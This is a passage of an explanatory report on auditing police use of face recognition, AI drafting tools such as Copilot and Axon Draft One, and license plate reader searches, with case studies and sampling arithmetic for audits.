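Face recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the newspaper that nobody had independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Federal tests in 2019 also found that some programs were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as they were to misidentify white men.

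Human reviewers don't reliably catch these errors, because people are poor at telling similar-looking strangers apart. They may also trust a computer's ranking too much, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer had put that print near the top of its list. In Detroit's best-known wrongful arrest, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates. She later testified that she "loved" how his facial hair and lips matched the thief's.

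Many police departments therefore treat a match only as a lead. The St. Louis policy describes results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers to use them as the sole basis for a decision. Officers need other evidence connecting the person to the crime, such as fingerprints, phone location data or stolen goods.

If a witness picks the software's match from a photo lineup, that is much weaker confirmation than it seems. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that the software may have found someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. The witness is then repeating the software's comparison, with the same risk of choosing a lookalike.

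### Arrests without independent evidence

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition and asked them for records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Forty departments provided some. At 17 of them, the records were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against the department's own policy.

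The figure is a share of departments, not arrests, so it doesn't mean that police skipped corroboration in two-thirds of cases. The 23 departments were the ones that kept detailed records and agreed to share them, so they weren't a random sample. Departments without such records could be better or worse, and an outsider could not tell for most of the 75.

Police who break the rule may still arrest the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, police made arrests in four cases without corroborating the match. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending in January 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended letting officers "use common sense and available methods" to identify suspects, but confirming a match by eye is the step that failed in Detroit.

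Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a department can break the rule while appearing to follow it. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, a detective ran a still from a blurry video through face recognition software, although the program's manual called for a high-quality image. A hood and a surgical mask partly covered the attacker's face. The software returned several names, and the detective chose Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

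Police then showed photographs of six men to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him, and he eventually chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges the next month.

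Police sometimes arrested the person face recognition had identified despite having contrary evidence. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, they arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery after a face recognition search, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate check on the day of the fraud. Corroboration would have helped there too, because the rule requiring it also protects people from mistakes the software didn't make.

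The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams in his lawsuit against Detroit, later put the number at more than a dozen. The list in its *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes arrests from July and August 2025.

The true number is probably higher, because people can't challenge a search they don't know about. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that police departments in 15 states gave The Washington Post records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition, and that the people arrested often didn't know police had used it. As of January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified," and his lawyer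 learned about the software from the police report.

Police credit face recognition with solving difficult cases, and they can use it without breaking the rule. After the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used it along with phone location data and social media posts. Their work led to more than 1,200 convictions.

Detroit made the same principle binding in its June 2024 settlement with Williams. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would collect independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant for someone the software had returned as a possible match.

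### Federal agents who searched without training

Officers need to know how unreliable a face recognition match can be before they can treat it as a lead. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether seven law enforcement agencies trained their staff to use outside face recognition services. The agencies used four such services between October 2019 and March 2022.

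GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that none of the seven federal law enforcement agencies it reviewed required face recognition training at first. Staff at the six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches before any training requirement was in place. By April 2023, two agencies had begun requiring training. EFF's analysis of the audit noted that the total number of searches is unknown because some systems at the FBI and Customs and Border Protection did not track them.

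FBI officials had told the bureau's ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to complete training to use one of the services. In practice the FBI only recommended the training, so the reviewers had been judging the program in the mistaken belief that it was required. Of the 196 staff who had used the service, 10 had completed face recognition training.

The agencies have since made changes, and GAO has closed seven of its ten recommendations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement now gives accounts for the service Clearview AI only to trained staff and reviews the accounts every year. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and told staff to stop using such services. The FBI made training mandatory in December 2023, and GAO closed that recommendation based on the new policy. GAO's published update doesn't include how many FBI users have completed the training since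 then, even though an earlier count had exposed the problem.

The three open recommendations concern privacy requirements. Two are for the Department of Justice, which had given no expected completion date as of January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security was still working on the third in June 2025.

GAO examined training, policies and the number of searches. It didn't check what agents did with the results, so we can't tell from its audit how often they made arrests without corroborating evidence.

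### Better results in Wales, mixed results elsewhere

The most favorable audit is from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which examined South Wales Police and Gwent Police in 2025. According to Computer Weekly, it was the ICO's first formal audit of a British police force's face recognition. The forces had agreed to take part. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations.

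The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gives the forces' live and retrospective use of face recognition the highest rating, "high" assurance. Staff assessed every retrospective search afterward and reported the statistics to oversight meetings, whereas few American departments keep any records of their use. South Wales Police could show that it had lawfully obtained the images on its live watchlists. The ICO said in its announcement that trained staff reviewed matches to reduce the risk of discrimination.

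The ICO found more weaknesses in retrospective use of face recognition, making 11 recommendations about it and six about live use. Most concerned documents that were overdue for review and inconsistent records of how long to keep data. These problems are minor compared with jailing someone on the basis of a match.

The audit is good evidence that the two forces had working procedures, but weaker evidence that officers corroborated each match. ICO (2025) explained that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology." The published summary doesn't give the number of searches that led to arrests or describe the other evidence police had in those cases.

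The ICO then audited Essex and Leicestershire. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition after finding potential problems with accuracy and bias. The pause suggests that someone was monitoring the system and willing to act. The ICO also recommended that all forces routinely test for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. In December 2025 the Home Office had identified historic bias in the algorithm police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database.

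By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The ICO concluded that "compliance remains inconsistent overall," Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Some forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and better records of where images came from. Others had to do more to check that their systems were accurate. The Welsh results are therefore not typical of British police, even among the few forces the ICO has audited.

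The outcome of an audit also depends on the standard applied, because a force can comply with data protection law and still fall short of what some critics think it should do. In 2022 Evani Radiya-Dixit, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tested three police uses of face recognition against a broader set of ethical and legal requirements. All three failed, according to Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*.

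### The West Midlands chief who said his force did not use AI

Police choose a dedicated system for face recognition and can count its users, but a general AI assistant may come with ordinary office software, and staff can use it for almost anything. In the winter of 2025–26, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, found out how hard it can be to know when staff are using one.

On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group led by Birmingham City Council decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa, as the police had recommended. After heavy public criticism, the group prepared to reconsider the ban and asked the police for a written report. The report, dated October 24, described a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place.

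The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave Parliament's Home Affairs Committee two wrong explanations. On December 1 he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On January 6, 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the error had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

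Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, was reviewing the case for the government at the time. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that Guildford had also told inspectors that nobody had used AI for the report. Another interviewee from the force contradicted Guildford and called the fictitious match "an AI hallucination," meaning a false statement that a model had generated.

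The invented match was the most conspicuous error linked to Copilot, but not the only one. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that Copilot was also the source of some key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of the questionable information in a police letter of October 10 also came from an AI search, so AI-generated material reached the safety group's chair before the group decided on the ban.

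It is unclear how much this material influenced the outcome. Police had real intelligence of a high risk of disorder, and Cooke found the oral briefings at the October 7 and 16 meetings more accurate than the written documents. He and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police assessment. People who already think the fans are dangerous are less likely to question a claim that supports their view, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot.

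West Midlands Police did have a Copilot policy. At a meeting before the error came to light, an assistant chief constable said the force had already set out who could have Copilot and what they could use it for, according to minutes quoted by The Jewish Chronicle. The force planned to reserve the tool for office-based support staff. It was still working out what training they needed, and expected training every officer to be very expensive.

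The Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence suggesting that the Copilot use behind the report was unauthorized and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled Parliament. By January 6, however, people within the force had disclosed the use of AI, and Guildford had had five weeks since the first hearing to find out about it. The committee criticized him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity."

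Several people could have caught the errors before the force sent out the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not gone through it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, and the most senior officials approved it anyway. Their approval met a formal requirement for human review, but nobody had checked whether a well-known London club had played the match.

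Poor records made it harder to reconstruct what had happened. An officer threw away handwritten notes of a call with Dutch police after turning them into an email. Inspectors also received no evidence that officers took notes at the time for several key documents.

Guildford retired in January 2026. His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot "until further notice" and announced training, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. To enforce the suspension, the force needs to know what staff are doing, which it did not know before.

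In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints about police in England and Wales, notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings (IOPC, 2026). Another is Guildford, who may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC had not reached any findings.

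Other forces also have written rules. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* names Copilot among the tools it covers. According to the Home Office's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers have led most police work on AI in England and Wales and answer for it to elected commissioners. That arrangement relies on chief officers knowing which AI tools their staff use. In the West Midlands, a commissioner who asked about AI in early January could have received the same wrong answer that Parliament did.

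### Why the AI's first draft matters

Police also use generative AI to write reports about arrests and other incidents, and prosecutors and judges rely on these reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in missing details and sign it.

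In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One did not keep the model's original text. A log could show that an officer had used the tool, but once the officer had edited the draft, nobody could tell which words came from the model. If the final report contained a false statement, the officer could blame the software, and a defense lawyer could not check whether that was true.

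California's Senate Bill 524, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires police who use AI for a report to say so on each page and name the program. The officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

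The signature makes the officer responsible for the report, which matters if the case goes to court. But an officer can sign without reading the draft, so the signature doesn't show whether the officer reviewed it. A checkbox in the software has the same weakness if officers must tick it to file a report. Every filed report will then have a tick, just as every license plate search has a reason once that field is mandatory.

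The first draft is more useful because a reviewer can use it to test the officer's work. The reviewer could take a random sample of reports, compare the drafts with the recordings and mark the model's mistakes. The share of those mistakes left in the signed reports would show how well officers were checking. Counting edits would be easier but less informative, since an accurate draft may need no changes, and an officer may correct a draft's spelling but miss a false statement.

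To review a face recognition search, a reviewer would need the original image, the full list of candidates and the examiner's reasons for choosing one. They would also need to know when and how police obtained the other evidence, so they could judge whether it still pointed to the suspect without the match. The sample of searches reviewed should include some that led to no arrest. If examiners almost never reject the software's candidates, even when the images are poor, they are probably not checking them closely.

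For a research tool like Copilot, the equivalent is a link from each factual claim to a source that a person has opened. If a West Midlands reviewer had asked for the source of the West Ham match, they would have found that there was none.

Keeping candidate lists means storing the faces of innocent people, so the lists need a deletion date, as search logs do. Comparing a report with an hour of video takes far longer than reading the report, so reviewers could do it for only a sample of reports.

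Gatlin's case shows why the additional evidence can be worth collecting. The guard had circled Gatlin's photograph and signed his name, so the paperwork recorded a witness identification. Only body camera video showed that the guard had first chosen someone else and that a detective had steered him. The prosecutor learned of the video months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it in a deposition.

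## Which audit designs find violations, and what can a sample miss?

Tests that cover an entire search log, such as counting how often each officer looked up the same plate, have exposed serious misuse of license plate readers. Small random samples are better suited to finding common paperwork errors. If one search in a hundred is improper, a reviewer who checks 15 searches will probably find no improper ones. Even a large sample won't help if the reviewer accepts any plausible-sounding reason for a search.

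### Seven approaches

An audit's design includes who does the reviewing and how they choose what to review. For example, a police sergeant could review a random sample of searches, or only those that software has flagged as unusual. Many audits combine such approaches.

| Approach | What reviewers examine | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by the unit that runs the system | The full log, and case files if they choose | Any kind of misuse, if they look hard | Misuse by the reviewers or their close colleagues |
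| Review of flagged searches | Searches that software marks as unusual | Heavy or odd use | A few searches that look ordinary |
| Keyword search | The stated reason for every search | Purposes that users openly state | Vague or false reasons |
| Random sampling | A small part of the log | Common errors | Rare misuse |
| Outside audit of the internal audit | The department's audit methods and records | Skipped or careless reviews | Misuse that left no trace in those records |
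| Independent audit with direct system access | Accounts, settings and stored data | Old accounts, overdue data, missing logs | False reasons, unless auditors also get case files |
| Outsiders' analysis of released logs | Whatever the department releases | Patterns across agencies | Anything redacted, and whether a real case existed |

An outside audit of an internal audit is the least familiar of these designs. Austin's city council, for example, directed the Office of the City Auditor to audit the police department's own audit process.

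### What 15 searches can show

Police in Lincoln, California, audit their officers' Flock searches twice a year. Sergeant Goin reviewed 15 randomly selected searches and reported to the police chief that all of them served a legitimate purpose (*Biannual Flock Audit*, 2026). Two had no case number, although the officers had entered an offense type and a reason. The department emailed its staff a reminder of the rules.

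Simple probability shows how likely such an audit is to catch misuse. Suppose a share p of all searches is improper. A search drawn at random then has a 1 − p chance of being proper, and the chance that n such searches are all proper is (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one improper search is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of searches are improper, a sample of 15 has a 14 percent chance of including one. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, reviewers would need to sample 299 searches (the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05). With two 15-search audits a year, Lincoln would need ten years to review that many.

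The same formula gives the highest misuse rate consistent with a clean sample. If 18 percent of searches were improper, a sample of 15 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing only proper ones. At 95 percent confidence, a clean sample of 15 therefore rules out only misuse rates above about 18 percent. The true rate may well be zero, but a rate of 5 or 10 percent could also produce a clean sample.

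Lincoln's sample was much better suited to finding missing case numbers. If 13 percent of all searches lack one, as in the sample, a sample of 15 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one such search. But 15 searches are too few to estimate the share precisely, since finding two without case numbers is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent.

All these figures assume that every search is equally likely to be selected. But Sacramento's audit drew all its searches from ten days, so it could have missed a few weeks of misuse between those days.

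### Does the sample have to grow with the log?

Alameda, California, requires its police to audit at least ten randomly selected license plate reader searches a year. The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026), a blog post, reports that the department reviewed ten of its 1,637 searches for 2024 and ten of its 10,413 for 2025. The author calls the audit "a good-faith effort" but a ceremonial one.

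The criticism is right about the size of the sample, but the falling percentage isn't always a problem. If 1 percent of searches are improper, a random sample of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including an improper one in either year. That chance depends on the number of searches reviewed and hardly at all on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

The percentage of searches sampled matters when the log grows but the number of improper searches stays the same. If one officer makes ten improper searches each year, Alameda's chance of drawing at least one falls from about 6 percent to 1 percent as the number of other searches grows.

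The table shows what different sample sizes can do, including the 67 searches that police in Lexington, Kentucky, reviewed for one quarter of 2024.

| Searches reviewed | Chance of drawing at least one improper search if 1% are improper | Highest misuse rate a clean sample leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Alameda) | 10% | 26% |
| 15 (Lincoln) | 14% | 18% |
| 67 (Lexington) | 49% | 4% |
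| 299 | 95% | 1% |

### Matching the reason to a case

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every improper search they draw. If they recognize only a share s, the chance that any one draw exposes misuse is p multiplied by s, and the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 1 percent of searches are misuse, reviewers who recognize half of the misuse they see must read 598 searches to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case. Reviewers who recognize a tenth of it must read nearly 3,000, and those who recognize none of it will find nothing even if they read the whole log.

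A case in Shively, Kentucky, shows how s can fall close to zero. Prosecutors charged an officer there who had allegedly searched 2,048 times for two vehicles registered to his child's mother, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, but police said the woman was not the subject of one. A reviewer who read only the stated reasons could have drawn dozens of these searches and approved every one.

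To raise s, reviewers have to compare each search with the case file. Confirming that the case number is real isn't enough, because the detective in Tooele County, Utah, would have passed that check.

Flock's planned case code should make part of this check automatic. The code will come from the department's records system and tie each search to a specific case, according to AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026). Officers will be able to override this in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review. The code should stop people from typing random characters, but an officer could still attach a search for a former partner to an unrelated burglary.

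A search logged with a meaningless reason can also be legitimate. Government Technology's *ALPR Audit Takeaways* describes a Lexington detective who typed "123456" as the reason for a search in April 2023. Reviewers found that the search was part of a shooting investigation. Auditors can use case records to clear officers like this one as well as to catch officers who lie.

### Two audits of the same searches in Lexington

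In 2024 two units of the Lexington police audited searches from the same three months and reached different conclusions about the quality of the entries.

The Intelligence Unit, which runs the system, did the first audit. *Quarterly Flock Audit April* (Richardson, 2024) counted about 21,400 searches from April to June, with 2,805 distinct reasons. The unit reviewed every reason and concluded that all were detailed enough and that all the searches were legitimate.

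The Public Integrity Unit, which doesn't operate the cameras, checked far fewer entries but did so more thoroughly. It removed duplicates and used a random number generator to select 1 percent of the remaining entries (Taylor 2024, *Public Integrity Unit Flock Quarterly Audit 2nd Quarter 2024*). The unit checked each of the 67 selected entries for a case number, a vehicle description and a reason, then used dispatch notes, crime reports or vehicle records to confirm that the search was part of the officer's work. It confirmed all but two this way, and the officers' lieutenants easily explained those.

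The Integrity Unit found no misuse either, but it found multiple entries with a case number and no other reason, and the department gave its sergeants and lieutenants refresher training. The Intelligence Unit had reviewed every reason and reported no such problem. It may have considered a case number enough, while the Integrity Unit worked from a list of required contents for each entry. The Integrity Unit found more with a small sample, clear criteria and outside records than the Intelligence Unit did with a complete review that appears to have relied on the reasons alone.

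After the training, the Intelligence Unit audited the following quarter and again approved every reason, 3,144 this time (Richardson, 2024, *Quarterly Flock Audit July*). The entries may have improved, but the audit can't show whether they did, because the unit had also approved every reason before the training.

The Integrity Unit removed duplicate searches before drawing its random sample. This saves reviewers from checking the same investigation repeatedly, but it can also hide a stalker. If an officer searches for one car 2,000 times and gives the same reason each time, those searches might be reduced to a single entry, which is no more likely to be drawn than a search someone made once.

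The Intelligence Unit ran a test that could catch this pattern, looking more closely whenever one user had searched for the same plate more than ten times. It also checked 86 plates that officers had searched for in more than one month, and attributed 28 to stolen vehicles and 13 to narcotics investigations. Repeated searches therefore often have an ordinary explanation. But the Shively officer also claimed a narcotics investigation, so a reviewer would need to confirm that explanation from the case file.

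### When a few officers do most of the harm

A random sample of searches estimates the share that is improper, but not how many officers are responsible. A misuse rate of 1 percent in a log of 20,000 searches could mean that 200 officers each made one improper search or that one officer made 200. Sampling some searches from each officer can help find those responsible.

Suppose 200 officers make 20,000 searches in a quarter, roughly as in Lexington, and one officer looks up a partner's car seven times. The department has time to review 1,000 searches, and its reviewers recognize any misuse they see.

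| The officer's total searches | Chance of catching the officer with 1,000 random searches | Chance with five random searches from each officer |
|---|---|---|
| 20, of which 7 are improper | 30% | 92% |
| 500, of which 7 are improper | 30% | 7% |

Sampling by user works very well when most of a person's searches are improper, but badly for a busy detective whose seven improper searches are hidden among hundreds of legitimate ones. A department therefore also needs targeted tests that search the whole log for particular signs of misuse.

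Counting repeated searches for one plate is the most obvious of these tests. In February 2026 Milwaukee police accused an officer of tracking a person he was dating and that person's ex nearly 200 times. The department's monthly audit now examines how often officers search for the same plate and each officer's search patterns, according to TMJ4's *Milwaukee police announce changes to license plate reader system amid misuse concerns*.

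Auditors can also compare the searched plates with cars that belong to the officers and their families. *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse* (Abusaid and Rolfes, 2026) reports that police in Fayetteville, Georgia, found during an audit that three officers had allegedly looked up their own plates or those of people they knew. Someone checking whether the cameras had recorded their own car might search only once, so a count of repeated searches would miss it.

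Any threshold will miss some misuse. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) describes a detective who lost his job after running his wife's plate seven times. Lexington's limit of ten would not have flagged him, while a limit of five would have flagged him along with many officers who were looking for stolen cars.

### Flagged searches and false alarms

Software can run such tests continuously. Flock's Audit Assistance looks for abnormal search behavior and locks the user out until an administrator reviews the activity. About a third of Flock's police customers had turned it on before the company announced in August 2026 that it would become mandatory, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*.

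The tool flagged the Shively officer's searches on a Monday in August, and police arrested him the next day. A random sample is unlikely to lead to an arrest that fast. But the alleged searches took place between January and May, including 241 while the woman had a protection order against him. A lockout can prevent harm only if the tool is running during the misuse.

Kalamazoo, Michigan, focuses its license plate reader audits on flagged searches. The city's public safety department changed its policy in the summer of 2026 to require monthly audits, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo Public Safety Reports Results of License Plate Reader Audit* (2026). In November, Captain Chuck Mason told a citizens' review board that the department had reviewed every flagged search from October and found all of them within policy, according to Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October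 License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026).

A sample of 15 can miss violations by chance. Reviewing every flagged search avoids that problem, but it covers only the searches that the software flags. If the software flags only heavy use, the review would miss an officer who looked up a neighbor twice. Kalamazoo could find out what the flags miss by also checking a random sample of unflagged searches against case files.

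The October audit was also the first to include a second plate reader system, Insight. An audit of one system can't detect misuse of another, and officers who know which system their department audits can use the other.

After Atlanta's mayor ordered a review of the year's Flock searches, the city flagged about 79 of 115,578 (0.07 percent) for further investigation, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). The city stressed that a flagged search was not necessarily a violation. Even if all 79 were improper, a random sample would need more than 4,000 searches for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

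Atlanta's actual misuse rate could be higher or lower than 0.07 percent, because some of the flagged searches may have been proper and the review may have missed improper ones. If 0.1 percent of the searches were improper, there would be about 116 of them, and the review would have missed at least 37.

False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare, even with a tool that catches most of it. For example, a hypothetical log might contain 20,000 searches, 20 of them improper. If a tool flags 18 of those 20 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper searches, it raises about 200 false alarms, and only about one flag in 12 points to real misuse. Reviewers who have cleared dozens of innocent officers may start clearing flagged searches without looking closely.

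False alarms also harm officers. Under Flock's new rule, a detective who searches intensively for a kidnapper's car could lose access in the middle of the case. The Milton detective's lawyer says that he was dealing with a medical emergency when he searched for his wife's car. The seven searches would look the same in a log whether or not that is true, so someone has to check the times, interview the people involved and look for other records of the emergency.

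### Keyword searches and outside readers

Keyword searches are easy to run on logs of any size, which makes them useful for finding rare subjects. An audit in Columbus, Ohio, covered almost 20 million searches and found more than 15,000 related to immigration, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). Those were less than 0.1 percent of the total, so a random sample of 15 searches would have had about a 1 percent chance of including at least one.

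Such counts are best read as minimums when they rely on what users typed, like the results of the Los Angeles keyword checks. The Wisconsin Examiner found in audit data that Wisconsin officers' reasons have included "investigation," "suspicious" and a single period.

Keyword matches also need the same follow-up as other flags, because a match doesn't prove a violation, as Tiburon's police chief argued.

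Journalists, advocacy groups and residents can run many of these tests if a department releases its logs. In Texarkana, Texas, a local news site reviewed the police department's log for July 6 to August 4, 2026. The log contained 305 searches, two-thirds of which reached more than 1,000 other agencies (Walsh, 2026, *Texarkana, Texas police ran 305 license plate reader searches*). Outsiders can also compare logs from several places, as Secure Justice did in Northern California.

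Drivers can recognize misuse that an auditor would miss. A woman may know why a particular officer would search for her car, even if the stated reason looks fine to a stranger. *Have you been Flocked?* (Komer, 2026) reports that a website now lets people check whether their plates appear in released logs. The website works only for logs that include plate numbers, and Flock has removed those from agencies' logs of outside searches.

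Outsiders normally can't see the case files, however, so they can identify suspicious searches but rarely prove that one was improper. Releasing more detail also has risks. Alameda blacked out the sensitive parts of its published audit memo, but readers could copy the hidden text and see officers' names and parts of their searches. The city corrected the document after the blogger noticed.

### Independence and access

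A reviewer who belongs to the department may hesitate to accuse a colleague or embarrass the chief, but can open case files, question officers and check work schedules without asking permission. Internal audits do find misuse. One in Savannah, Georgia, led to the arrest of three former officers and a former civilian employee, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026).

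An outside auditor without that access may find less. In December 2025 LOGIS audited the police department in St. Paul, Minnesota, at the department's request. It read the policy, interviewed staff and examined screenshots that the police provided, and found no violations of the state's plate reader law.

The police's evidence that officers followed the rules on using the data included a screenshot showing that the system required a reason and a case number for each search. The screenshot doesn't show what officers entered. The police also supplied their latest public log of use, but the audit doesn't describe testing any individual searches. Because the police chose what to show, the auditor would have had difficulty discovering problems that the department didn't know about or preferred not to mention.

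The Minneapolis city auditor's office, which is separate from the police, had better access because it could log in to the plate reader system and examine the data itself. Its report on 2023 and 2024, which the city sent to the legislature in March 2026, concludes that the police complied with every requirement in state law.

The police department complied fully with the law but still had weaknesses. No one was clearly responsible for reviewing the vendor's performance, so the department had never requested the vendor's assurance reports. Staff restricted access to people who needed it for their jobs and reviewed that access periodically, but the department had not formally approved detailed procedures for managing access or checking deletion. If the people who knew the routine left, their successors might not continue it.

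Direct access made the Minneapolis findings more credible than St. Paul's, but it doesn't settle whether each search had a proper purpose. The published report doesn't give the number of searches tested or describe any comparison with case files. An auditor can confirm from the system alone that a log exists and that old data is gone, but needs police records from outside the system to judge why an officer searched for a plate.

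Access lists are easier to check completely. Auditors in Brooklyn Center, another Minnesota city, reviewed every user's role and found that it matched the person's job, according to Minnesota Security Consortium's *Brooklyn Center Police Department 2025 ALPR Audit Executive Summary*. An earlier outside audit of Minneapolis, in 2023, found accounts still open for people who had left the department or no longer needed access. Sampling a list of a few hundred accounts makes little sense, because a sample could miss an account that still lets a former employee in.

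An audit's independence also depends on who sets the standard and who receives the results. The sergeant in Lincoln reported to the chief, who would have to answer for any misuse. Kalamazoo's police review their own searches but present the findings to a citizens' board in public, which at least makes it harder to hide a bad result. DeFlock The USA's *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2026), citing a local news outlet, reports that police in Alexandria promised audits without naming a reviewer.

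An outside auditor can also measure how good the internal reviewers are. The auditor could take a sample of searches that the department approved, compare them with case files and count the improper ones that the reviewers missed. The auditor could also mix invented improper searches into the material without telling the reviewers which ones are invented. If the reviewers catch six out of ten, that gives a rough estimate of s, at least for misuse that resembles the test cases.

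### What a thorough audit would cost

The audit mainly requires staff time to match searches with cases. If each match takes ten minutes, Lincoln's 15 searches take two and a half hours, and a sample of 299 takes about 50. A large department can spare 50 hours a few times a year more easily than a small one can.

But small departments also have smaller logs. At the same pace, one person could check all 305 searches in a month of Texarkana's log in about 51 hours, or read just the stated reasons in an afternoon. With a log that size, a department might check every search its targeted tests flag and a random sample of the rest.

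Large departments get the most from their reviewers' time by letting software count repeated searches and compare user accounts with staff lists, so that reviewers can concentrate on case files. Reviewers should also check some searches chosen at random, since officers may learn what the software looks for and stay below its limits.

Publishing an audit's method takes little work, and readers need it to interpret a finding of no misuse. Pasadena's audit found none, but Pasadena Now reported neither how many searches the reviewers checked nor how they chose them. Finding no misuse in ten randomly chosen searches would rule out only misuse rates above 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 299 random searches, each matched to a case, that limit would fall to about 1 percent.

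## What happens after a violation is found?

Most agencies respond to a violation with a reminder or a software change, and few then measure whether compliance improves. The FBI is the best-documented exception. Justice Department lawyers kept checking its searches of Americans' communications for years after the first violations. About 9 percent of the searches they reviewed failed the legal test in 2021, compared with less than 1 percent in 2024–25. The lawyers also found a way of searching that the FBI had not been counting.

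### Reminders, software changes and lost access

The mildest response is a reminder. Police in Lincoln, California, emailed one to staff after finding that two of 15 sampled searches had no case number. A second sample of 15 would be too small to show whether the reminder had worked.

A software change is stronger because it doesn't depend on people remembering a rule. Flock says it has stopped its federal pilot programs and that sharing with federal agencies is now off by default, according to LAist. Outsiders can check a default like this in the sharing settings, as the San Mateo grand jury did when it found no out-of-state sharing in the county. But some changes aren't in place long enough to be judged fairly. For example, Austin's contract with Flock ended about two months after the city's police made the reason field mandatory.

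Cutting off a user's access stops that user immediately. San Francisco did this to an intelligence center that had run searches on behalf of outside agencies. Mill Valley is a rare case in which someone counted searches before and after a cutoff. Once the city had cut off six agencies, searches with apparent federal links disappeared from its log. The same people could still ask another agency to search for them.

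### How the FBI's searches went wrong

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. If an American emails one of those foreigners, the agencies may collect that email too. The FBI receives part of this collection, and its staff can search it by an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim, and rest on specific facts that make a result likely. This test, like the rules on license plate searches, depends on why the person is searching.

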